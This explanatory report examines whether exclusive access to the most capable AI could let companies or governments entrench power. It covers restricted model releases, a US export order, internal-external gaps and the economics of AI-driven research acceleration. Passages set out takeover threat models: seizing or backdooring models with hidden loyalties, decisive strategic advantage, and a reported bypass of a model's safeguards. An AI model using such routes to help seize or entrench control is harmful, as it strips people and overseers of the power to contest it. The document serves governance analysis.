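# Exclusive access to the most capable AI: could its holders entrench their power?

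## What exclusive access means, and how much of it exists now

An actor has exclusive access to artificial intelligence (AI) when it can use an AI capability at scale and others can use neither that capability nor a near equal. The actor may be a company, a government, or a few people inside either. Whoever decides how to use the AI is its holder. People who worry about exclusive access fear that a holder could get far enough ahead in research, hacking, persuasion or planning to gain power over everyone else, and then prevent anyone from taking that power away. The obvious doubts are that rivals may catch up, and that many people could block a holder's attempt to use AI to take control of a country.

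In 2026, two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, openly kept some of their strongest models from the public, and the US government used export controls to decide who could use a model that was already on sale.

### How developers train, run and release a model

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training sets. The developer first has the model predict enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusting the weights slightly after each error. The developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and earns rewards for passing tests. Training requires huge numbers of specialised chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what national governments can do about their dependence on foreign AI, reports that the cost of keeping up with the leaders multiplies by 2 to 3.5 every year.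 The finished weights are stored as a file. Kimi K3, a Chinese model announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights.

Running the model takes chips too. Each answer uses computing power in proportion to its length, measured in tokens (roughly, fragments of words). An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and when ten thousand agents run at once, each one uses computing power. Anyone who wants to use a model at scale therefore needs chips as well as the weights, or permission from someone who has both.

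Most leading developers sell access to their models but keep the weights on servers they control. Customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can filter the requests, turn a customer away, or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights and cannot take them back. In a staged release, which falls between secrecy and general sale, the developer's own staff use the model first, sometimes before training has ended, then selected partners, then the public, often with extra filters. The internal-external gap is the distance between the best AI a developer uses itself and the best it lets outsiders use, measured in months or in capability. "Frontier models" are the most capable models in existence at a given time, whether or not anyone outside the developer can use them.

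### Four questions

A claim of exclusive access says little until it answers four questions.

Exclusive access might shut out the public, rival companies, foreign governments, or most of the holder's own employees. A developer can be well ahead of all its customers but level with its main competitor. That raises different worries from a lead over everyone, because a competitor with an equal model can check what the developer does in a way that customers cannot.

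No model leads by the same margin at everything, so whether another model is "near equal" depends on the job. Woodward and Rogoyski report British and American government tests of Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from 41 known flaws in a web browser's engine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, the best result for any open-weight model, but that score includes credit for partial progress. It did not gain the ability to run code of its own choosing in any of the 41 cases, while the most capable closed models did so in an average of 20. Kimi K3 might be a near equal for someone studying software flaws, but not for someone trying to break into a system.

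Whether three months of exclusive access is a long lead depends on whether the holder needs a week or years to do something decisive with it.

Access also depends on how much computing power comes with it. Someone who can ask a model a few hundred questions a day has some access, but far less than a developer that can run thousands of copies on one problem.

Market share, wealth and ownership of chips are more familiar advantages that are easy to mistake for exclusive access. Market share measures sales, so a company could sell nine-tenths of all AI services and refuse nobody, while another could sell nothing and keep the world's best model for its own staff. Wealth can buy chips and researchers, but not a model that isn't for sale, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe the leading developers as commercially fragile, with borrowing far ahead of earnings. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control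 over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, but the owner of a data centre often has no say over who uses the model running in it. Anthropic's restricted models, for example, run partly on those three companies' clouds, but Anthropic picks the users. Owning chips could still give a company influence over whoever has exclusive access, or help it gain that access itself.

### The place of access in power concentration

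The figure for the three cloud companies comes from Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, which also offers the most usable definition of what people fear. Stead and Hobbs take their notion of power from the sociologist Max Weber, for whom an actor has power if it can get the outcomes it wants even when others resist. Extreme AI-driven power concentration, as they define it, has three necessary parts. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power. That actor or group uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people, whether politically, economically, by force, or by controlling what they know. And the disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, in "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

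Exclusive access is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for extreme concentration, because it belongs only to the first part and is not the only way to satisfy it. Stead and Hobbs call it "asymmetric software access" and list it alongside uneven access to hardware and what they call asymmetric advantage from AI, where everybody may have the models but one actor is better placed to benefit from them. Their examples of such an actor include a government that already has a large security service and a developer that sells to everyone but still captures nearly all the economic gain.

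In their account, asymmetric software access can arise at three speeds. It can come gradually, as a country or company builds a lead that reinforces itself. It can come rapidly, if one laboratory has an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI systems and progress becomes much faster. Or it can come instantly, when someone hacks the systems, gives them hidden loyalties, or seizes control of them through policy or force. The instant route requires no technical lead, so someone could take over the best model without being able to build it.

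No event in 2026 meets the whole definition, but several are relevant to its first part. They show how much depends on the answers to the four questions.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not sell it to the public, citing the risk of hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in a system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the model and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, work that takes human professionals days.

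Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Google (which builds competing models), and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use the model for defence, with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic. By early June, roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries had access, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

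Access shared by 200 organisations is still largely exclusive in the sense that matters for power. The partners were users, but Anthropic alone decided who had access and for what purpose, and it could have removed them.

The arrangement lasted nine weeks in its original form. On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, and gave the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. In Fable 5, separate AI systems detect requests that involve cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a rival model on this one's answers), and pass them to an older, weaker model. More than 95% of sessions in the early data involved no such switch, and in those the public in effect got the full performance of Mythos 5. The lead over the public, which in April had covered everything the model could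 do, had therefore shrunk to a few subjects. Anthropic says it filters distillation requests because copies might circulate without safeguards, but this filter also protects the lead by slowing diffusion, the spread of a capability from the leader to others.

The best outside estimate of how large the advantage was while it lasted comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The research group combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and plotted models on it by date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. This is a lead over the trend line rather than over rivals, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was itself two or three months ahead of the same line.

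Epoch AI was much less sure about the model's advantage in finding new flaws. Twenty-one organisations, most of which had access to the model, recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic's credits had also paid for far more searching than usual, and older models given the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

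Anthropic did not hold this position alone for long. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, and by August Epoch AI was saying that two companies controlled this level of hacking ability, through their access programmes and the limits on their public models, and that open-weight models did not yet have it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that OpenAI, too, reserves unrestricted access for vetted researchers, governments and corporate partners. In October Anthropic replaced invitations with applications, which security professionals can now submit for one of three tiers of access. This procedure is fairer, but Anthropic still runs it.

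### The June 2026 restrictions

The US government intervened three days after Fable 5 went on sale. It had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared, so the early record relies heavily on Anthropic's own account. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises on export rules, gives the fullest legal description in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). These sources and Anthropic's notices give the following sequence.

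| Date (2026) | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Anyone | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence before any foreign person may have either model; Anthropic switches both off | None | None |
| 26 June | A second letter exempts certain trusted partners, for Mythos 5 only | None | Some US organisations |
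| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | None until the next day | Some US organisations, with talks on the rest |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Anyone | Anthropic announces access restored |

The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff, and it took effect at once. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running. The exemption of 26 June covered the foreign employees of Anthropic and its trusted partners, but not ordinary users of Fable 5, in the United States or abroad, who waited nineteen days in all for access to return.

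The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that the method exposed nothing special, because the report contained one demonstration of an attack and every other model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including small models and an open-weight one. Anthropic has an interest in the matter. Mayer Brown, which has less of one, finds some factual basis for the government's concern about foreign military intelligence but calls a licence requirement for every foreign person unprecedented. The legal theory was also new. Commerce treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had held in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if the underlying technology was not transferred. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

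The episode shows that a company may not have sole control over access to its models. Anthropic decided who could use its models until a government department overruled it, in one evening and without published criteria. This resembles the instantaneous route that Stead and Hobbs describe, except that Commerce took access away from others and did not take the model for itself. A rule meant to keep a capability from people who might misuse it can also concentrate that capability. As Anthropic describes it, the order did not apply to the company's American staff, so in principle they could keep using models that no customer could use. The internal-external gap grew overnight to the full difference between Fable 5 and the next-best model on sale.

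OpenAI accepted something milder when it launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June. At the government's request, it began with a limited preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It planned general release within weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that the company called this voluntary. It also reports that a presidential order earlier that month had told agencies to set up a scheme under which developers may show the government powerful new models up to 30 days before wider release. During that time, officials would have some use of a model the public lacked, though for testing and presumably on a modest scale.

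### Unreleased models and the computing power behind them

Glasswing and the June order concerned publicly known models. The gap in access may be larger for unreleased ones. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. More than two dozen sources described debates over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.

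The sources are anonymous, and the report doesn't give the length of the gap in months, but some public evidence is consistent with it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model has helped to produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. The staff are considering internal-only use because they are afraid of what the models might do in the world, so a lasting monopoly on the best AI could arise this way without anyone wanting one.

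OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, is the clearest example of what a developer can do with a model that nobody else has. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that training of a new internal model began on 28 August. On 1 September, while training continued, the company set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a related question about fluids without viscosity. Encouraged, OpenAI moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that result, and eventually had about 10,000 working at once. They reached a solution 88 hours after the first agents started, having produced about 130 billion tokens.

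Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". That is about what one would expect, since 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million at the $50 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Fable 5, not counting the text the agents read. A rich university could pay that, perhaps once, but it could not have bought the model at any price. A mathematician with the model but only enough computing power for a hundred agents would have had the resources used for the smaller problem, but only about a hundredth of those used for the larger one. Nobody has reported how the same model does on Navier–Stokes with fewer agents, or how a public model does with ten thousand, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the model and how much from the computing power. The run does show that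 a test of exclusive access must cover both.

It also suggests that neither company has much of an advantage over the other, though each has a real and perhaps growing one over the public. OpenAI started its work because of a rumour about an Anthropic researcher and a mathematician in New York, who turned out to have solved another version of the fluid problem.

### Five claims in a chain

Between that situation and entrenched power lies an argument with several steps:

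1. The lead lasts long enough to matter, against release, copying, theft and independent discovery.
2. The lead gives its holder power over others, beyond success at mathematics or software.
3. The holder can use that power to make its own position hard to lose.
4. Outsiders, such as courts, legislatures, rivals, employees and the public, cannot see what is happening in time or cannot correct it.
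5. The holder does not give the advantage up of its own accord.

The argument needs all five claims, so it can be unlikely even if each claim is plausible. Someone who gave each claim a 70% chance, supposing the earlier ones true, would give all five together about a 17% chance. But the claims also affect one another, so nobody can judge them entirely separately. How long a lead must last depends on how quickly a holder could entrench itself. If that takes weeks, a lead of a few months is more than enough. A holder unwilling to share will try to lengthen the lead, and poor outside oversight makes every other step easier. Stead and Hobbs's definition covers acquiring and entrenching power but leaves out the holder's willingness to share the capability. The chain could break most easily at that step, since a holder who shares early enough never reaches the later ones.

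## Whether a lead in AI capability lasts

So far, leads in AI have lasted months rather than years, because rivals copy each other, staff change employers, and several companies work on the same ideas at once. Leads could become longer or more valuable because AI has begun to do AI research, which can turn a short lead into a large difference in capability, and because developers have growing reasons to keep their best models to themselves.

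### The gaps that outsiders can measure

Analysts usually measure a lead by taking the best open-weight model's score on a set of tests and looking up when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this on 3 December with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and by December Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

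The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Earlier open releases trailed by 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3), so the lag has not shrunk steadily. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin had extrapolated a similar plot, but Raschka measured a gap of three months on the date in that title. Kimi K3.1 Pro came close for a while. When Moonshot put it on sale in October, it trailed only one model on Artificial Analysis's main index, by 55 points to 58, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

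Other tests give wider gaps. On Epoch AI's own general index, open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. On cybersecurity alone, Epoch found a lag of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the test questions are public, but eight to ten where they are private. Tuning to familiar tests therefore probably makes open models look closer than they are. Nathan Lambert writes in his newsletter Interconnects that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind (*What comes next with open models*).

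A model half a year behind the best may still be good enough for a given task. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

None of these figures measures the gap to unreleased models. Raschka counts from the date a developer releases a closed model, and he adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before releasing it, then Kimi K3.1 Pro was about five months behind Anthropic in December, not three. Moonshot has private models as well, so the gap between the two companies' best models could be larger or smaller than 93 days. Epoch AI's cybersecurity figure has the same limitation, because outsiders cannot score a model if they cannot run it and its developer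 does not publish its results.

### Money, chips and governments

The cost of keeping up with the leaders rises steeply every year, which drives out developers who can't raise the money. But matching a leading model later costs much less than building it first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of two trends. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. Together, these trends imply that a developer matching the leader's model of a year ago needs only a twelfth to a fifteenth of the computing power the leader uses today, while one staying within three months of the leader needs about half.

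This would explain why open developers with far smaller budgets have stayed months rather than years behind. But the calculation assumes that the follower knows the better methods and that they work equally well on a small scale. Cunningham and colleagues question the second assumption, citing evidence that much recent progress in methods has helped very large training runs more than small ones.

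Revenue can also prolong a lead. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications*, describes a cycle in which computing power makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for more infrastructure. The cycle has been speeding up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026.

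But revenue does not yet pay for most of the chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers finance their spending largely with investors' money, so a follower with patient backers or a state behind it can stay in the race while losing money. Followers also take customers by charging less. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

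The supply of chips is far more concentrated than the market for models. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares layers of the AI industry using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, both below the 1,800 at which American agencies call a market highly concentrated. The special memory that AI chips need scores 4,174 and advanced chip packaging 8,100. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because a single company makes them.

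Such bottlenecks give no developer an advantage as long as the suppliers sell to all of them. But governments can use export controls to cut off some buyers, which can affect how long a lead lasts. The low score for models is also less reassuring than it looks, because it excludes models that customers cannot use.

A government could go further and merge its country's leading developers into one project. This would immediately lengthen the lead, without any new research. Anthropic and OpenAI are close together, so neither has much of a lead. If they merged, their nearest rival might be Moonshot, about three months behind on public models. The merged project would also have both companies' chips. It is much less certain that it would work as fast as two competitors do.

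### When AI does the research

Suppose a rival is three months behind the leader and both improve at the ordinary pace, so the gap in capability is three months of ordinary progress. The leader then automates its research and moves ten times faster, gaining ten months' worth of progress each month while the rival gains one. The gap grows to 12 months of ordinary progress after one month, 21 after two and 30 after three. The rival then automates its research too, and the gap stays at 30 for as long as both move at the same speed. In calendar time, the rival is three months behind throughout.

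In this example, the final gap in capability equals the delay multiplied by the new speed. The table adds two variations. In one, a developer's speed doubles when its capability reaches 30 months' worth of progress beyond the leader's starting point, and doubles again at 90. In the other, speed stays at ten but progress stops at 60.

| Months since the leader automated | Gap at a steady tenfold speed | Gap if speed rises with capability | Gap if progress stops at 60 |
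|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 9 | 30 | 120 | 0 |

If progress keeps speeding up, the gap keeps doubling, even though the rival reaches each step exactly three months after the leader. If there is a ceiling, the leader reaches it after six months and the rival catches up three months later. Some ceilings are easy to see, and Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs on the chips. If that code already reaches half of the possible efficiency, nobody can do more than double it.

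The example also assumes the delay stays at three months. A rival with too few chips might only reach fivefold speed, and the gap would then be 45 after six months and widen by 5 every month. If instead a leak lets the rival automate after one month, the gap stops at 12.

The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and the best measurement so far is closer to twofold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks until the end of October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks nearly twice as fast as before (central estimate 1.9 times, 95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. At twice the speed, a three-month delay equals six months of ordinary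 progress.

The estimate is uncertain. Other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence and that the assessment appeared shortly before the company's planned stock market listing. However, METR took no payment for the work, and other evidence points in the same direction as the estimate. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), cites Anthropic's own report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because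 of AI's ability to build its successors. He was arguing for a slower pace, which would shorten the leader's lead if no other developer slowed down.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Research that has doubled in speed will not necessarily keep getting faster. Better AI does more research, but researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work than the last. Economists therefore ask what would happen if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. Progress would accelerate by itself if each improvement added more than enough research to produce the next one, and slow down if it added less.

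Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a product of three numbers:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The response of capability to algorithms, estimated from the test scores of past models, is about 6.5. The product of these two numbers and the third, the response of research productivity to capability, exceeds 1 only if the third is above 1/6.5, or roughly 0.15. Each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index, about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%.

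One estimate puts the actual productivity gain at about 9% for each point of AI capability. In February 2025 there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study that year found that it slowed them down. Anthropic's models then gained 16 points, and its engineers came to report a fourfold productivity gain, which is roughly what sixteen successive gains of 9% produce. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, in which case the true gain per point would be below 9%.

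But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold boost had come from the last eight points, each of those would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the return has been increasing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits the condition in two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a given stock of chips produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans hold everything up. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and each task gets less. Both returns must therefore exceed 1:

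efficiency return = λη / β

capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Here β is how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is how much of extra research effort is useful rather than duplicated. η is how strongly better technology raises efficiency, μ is how strongly it shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do, and σ is how easily work on one research task can replace work on another.

Tadepalli uses data on recent progress to estimate a capability return of 3.45, well above the threshold, and an efficiency return of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. The rate at which efficiency is improving is the largest source of uncertainty about the outcome, accounting for 45% of it. Progress accelerated in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth, but in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the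 chips needed for training and for experiments. A shortage of chips for either could stop an acceleration that the model allows, so 49% may be too high.

Neither calculation conflicts with METR's finding, because Anthropic sped up while its chips and staff were growing, and the economists ask what would happen if they were not. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That horizon is shorter than the economists', but it may be more relevant here. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits progress. Even a spurt that ended after six months would open a wide gap in capability during that time.

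The lead might be uneven across fields. Automated research works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, so a leader could be years ahead in software but only slightly ahead in negotiation. Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that self-improvement is real but will not bring a fast takeoff. He still sees two or three laboratories consolidating into an oligopoly that stays ahead of everyone else, with the best models and the resources to build the next ones.

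### Why developers may stop releasing their best models

In December 2026, Patel predicted in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that the gap between the models AI companies use internally and the ones they release will widen by default. The essay argues that companies should have to release a model publicly before using it to build the next one.

If progress speeds up, the same delay between internal use and release means a larger gap in capability between the AI used internally and the AI available to the public. The calculation is the same as in the three-month example, with the public in place of the rival.

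Patel also expects the delay itself to grow, because releasing a model will become more of a burden. Before a developer can sell a model, it has to build filters against misuse, design the product, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners and deal with lawyers. It also has to train the model for things that customers want and AI research doesn't need, such as making slides. This work takes effort away from the next model, and the faster research moves, the more progress a developer loses with each week spent on it. Patel adds that once each new model puts another group of people out of work, a developer may fear that a release will provoke the government or the public in a way that internal research will not.

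Meanwhile the benefits of release shrink, since a company that expects to reach superintelligence first stands to earn far more from that than from selling today's models for a few more months. Patel, quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. The letter estimates that Anthropic's own staff and systems account for roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments or the company's own use of Claude. These are an investor's estimates, not company accounts. The first is more informative because only it comes with an earlier figure for comparison.

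Developers have commercial reasons to keep selling their best models. If Anthropic withheld its best model and OpenAI did not, Anthropic would lose customers and revenue to OpenAI. Withholding a model also deprives its developer of public feedback on it. Lambert suggests in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* that closed laboratories could pull ahead of open ones by training directly on user feedback. Anthropic held back Mythos-class models from general sale for only nine weeks, but staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have since discussed keeping future models internal.

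The first part of Patel's prediction requires the fewest assumptions. It holds if progress speeds up and release delays stay the same, and METR's estimate suggests that this has already begun at Anthropic. A developer can delay releases for longer only if it is so far ahead, or so well funded, that it can do without the customers.

### How capabilities spread

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is the cheapest way to catch up. *My Bets on Open Models, Mid-2026* attributes part of the Chinese open-weight laboratories' success on benchmarks to it. Distillation requires a steady supply of the leader's answers, so filters like the one in Fable 5 can slow it. Outsiders cannot distil a model that its developer never releases, so withholding a model slows the developer's rivals as well as depriving the public of it.

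Researchers also take knowledge of methods with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and people still move between the leading companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests how much they could take. It discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, part of its lead consists of facts short enough to fit in a report, which an employee who changes jobs could quickly pass on.

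Stealing the model's weights would close the gap at once, since a copy works as well as the original. But the leader could keep improving its model after the theft. If the leader is moving at ten times the ordinary speed, the copy will be ten months of ordinary progress behind after one month, unless the thief uses it to automate research too.

A developer that shows what its secret model can do also shows its rivals what is possible, even if it doesn't explain the method. Even a hint can be enough to prompt a rival to start work, as when a rumour led OpenAI to work on Navier–Stokes.

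Rivals may also find the method themselves. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Patel retells an argument by AI researcher Sholto Douglas that someone could have invented it two years earlier, because researchers already had the main idea. Discoveries of this kind are hard to keep exclusive, since everybody in the field can work from the same known ideas. AI that is good at combining those ideas should make independent discovery faster, and a follower can use public models for this. But if the leader's private model is much better at it, the leader will keep finding the next combination first.

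These routes spread knowledge or weights, but not chips. A competitor that already has enough chips can quickly use a leaked method, so a lead over it is hard to keep unless a government intervenes or the acceleration sustains itself. A university or small country without enough chips could not use the same information at scale, so a lead over it lasts until someone with chips decides to sell.

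## Whether a lead in AI becomes power over others

A lead in AI becomes power over others, in Weber's sense, only if it lets the holder get its way when others resist. A holder could use the best AI to prove theorems, write software and make a lot of money, and still have no more power over other people than any successful company has. Much of the writing on the subject starts from the extreme case, a lead large enough for the holder to take over the world.

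### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technology and other advantages that are enough for "complete world domination". *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reader's guide to the relevant chapter, separates Bostrom's question of whether an AI project will get such an advantage from his question of whether the project will use it. Whether a project gets one depends on what everyone else has at the time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

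A commercial lead in AI gives a company only limited power over others. Even if its model outsells all others, it can't force anybody to buy, and it can lose its customers to a better model. A company that dominates its market can raise prices and squeeze suppliers, but courts and legislatures can still break it up. Even an AI more capable than all of humanity might not give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. KatjaGrace points out that different people might control different copies of it, as usually happens with new technologies.

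*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic would be a singleton, and a world in which everyone enforced the same moral code might be one too. Neither requires a technological lead. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage might also never use it, in which case no singleton would form.

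A holder could also do serious harm with far less than world domination. A group that used AI to take control of one country would have enormous power over the people who live there, even if a nuclear-armed neighbour could still defy it. So most of the worry about concentrated power doesn't depend on anyone getting a decisive strategic advantage.

### Outgrowing everyone else

Tom Davidson explores a purely economic route to power over other countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The country that leads in AI might grow until every other economy was negligible by comparison, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson calls the essay speculative and holds its conclusions lightly.

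Economies have recently grown at a roughly constant rate, doubling about every 30 years. Two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson expects growth to keep speeding up once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do all or nearly all tasks at least as well as people, and robots can do the physical work too. A country could then spend its output on chips and robots, which would in effect be extra labour and produce more output. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

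The essay describes such growth with this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output, the rest of the world forms a single economy with the other 40%, and k is 0.0001. The units of time are arbitrary.

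| Time | Leader's output | Output of the rest | Leader's share | Leader's growth rate | Growth rate of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 150 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 6% | 1% |
| 165 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 60% | 1.2% |

The leader's output becomes infinite just before t = 167, which is impossible in a real economy, so the equation can only describe growth until physical limits slow it down. The leader's gain depends heavily on how long that takes. To reach 98%, the leader must eventually grow a hundred times as fast as it did at the start. If growth stopped accelerating at t = 100, the leader would have gained only nine percentage points.

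Davidson also explains the effect in terms of time, as one can for a lead in AI research. At today's growth rate of 3%, a country whose output is 50% larger than a rival's is 14 years ahead. If it is still 14 years ahead when economies double every two years, it is ahead by seven doublings, so its output is 128 times its rival's.

### Trade, suppliers and copying

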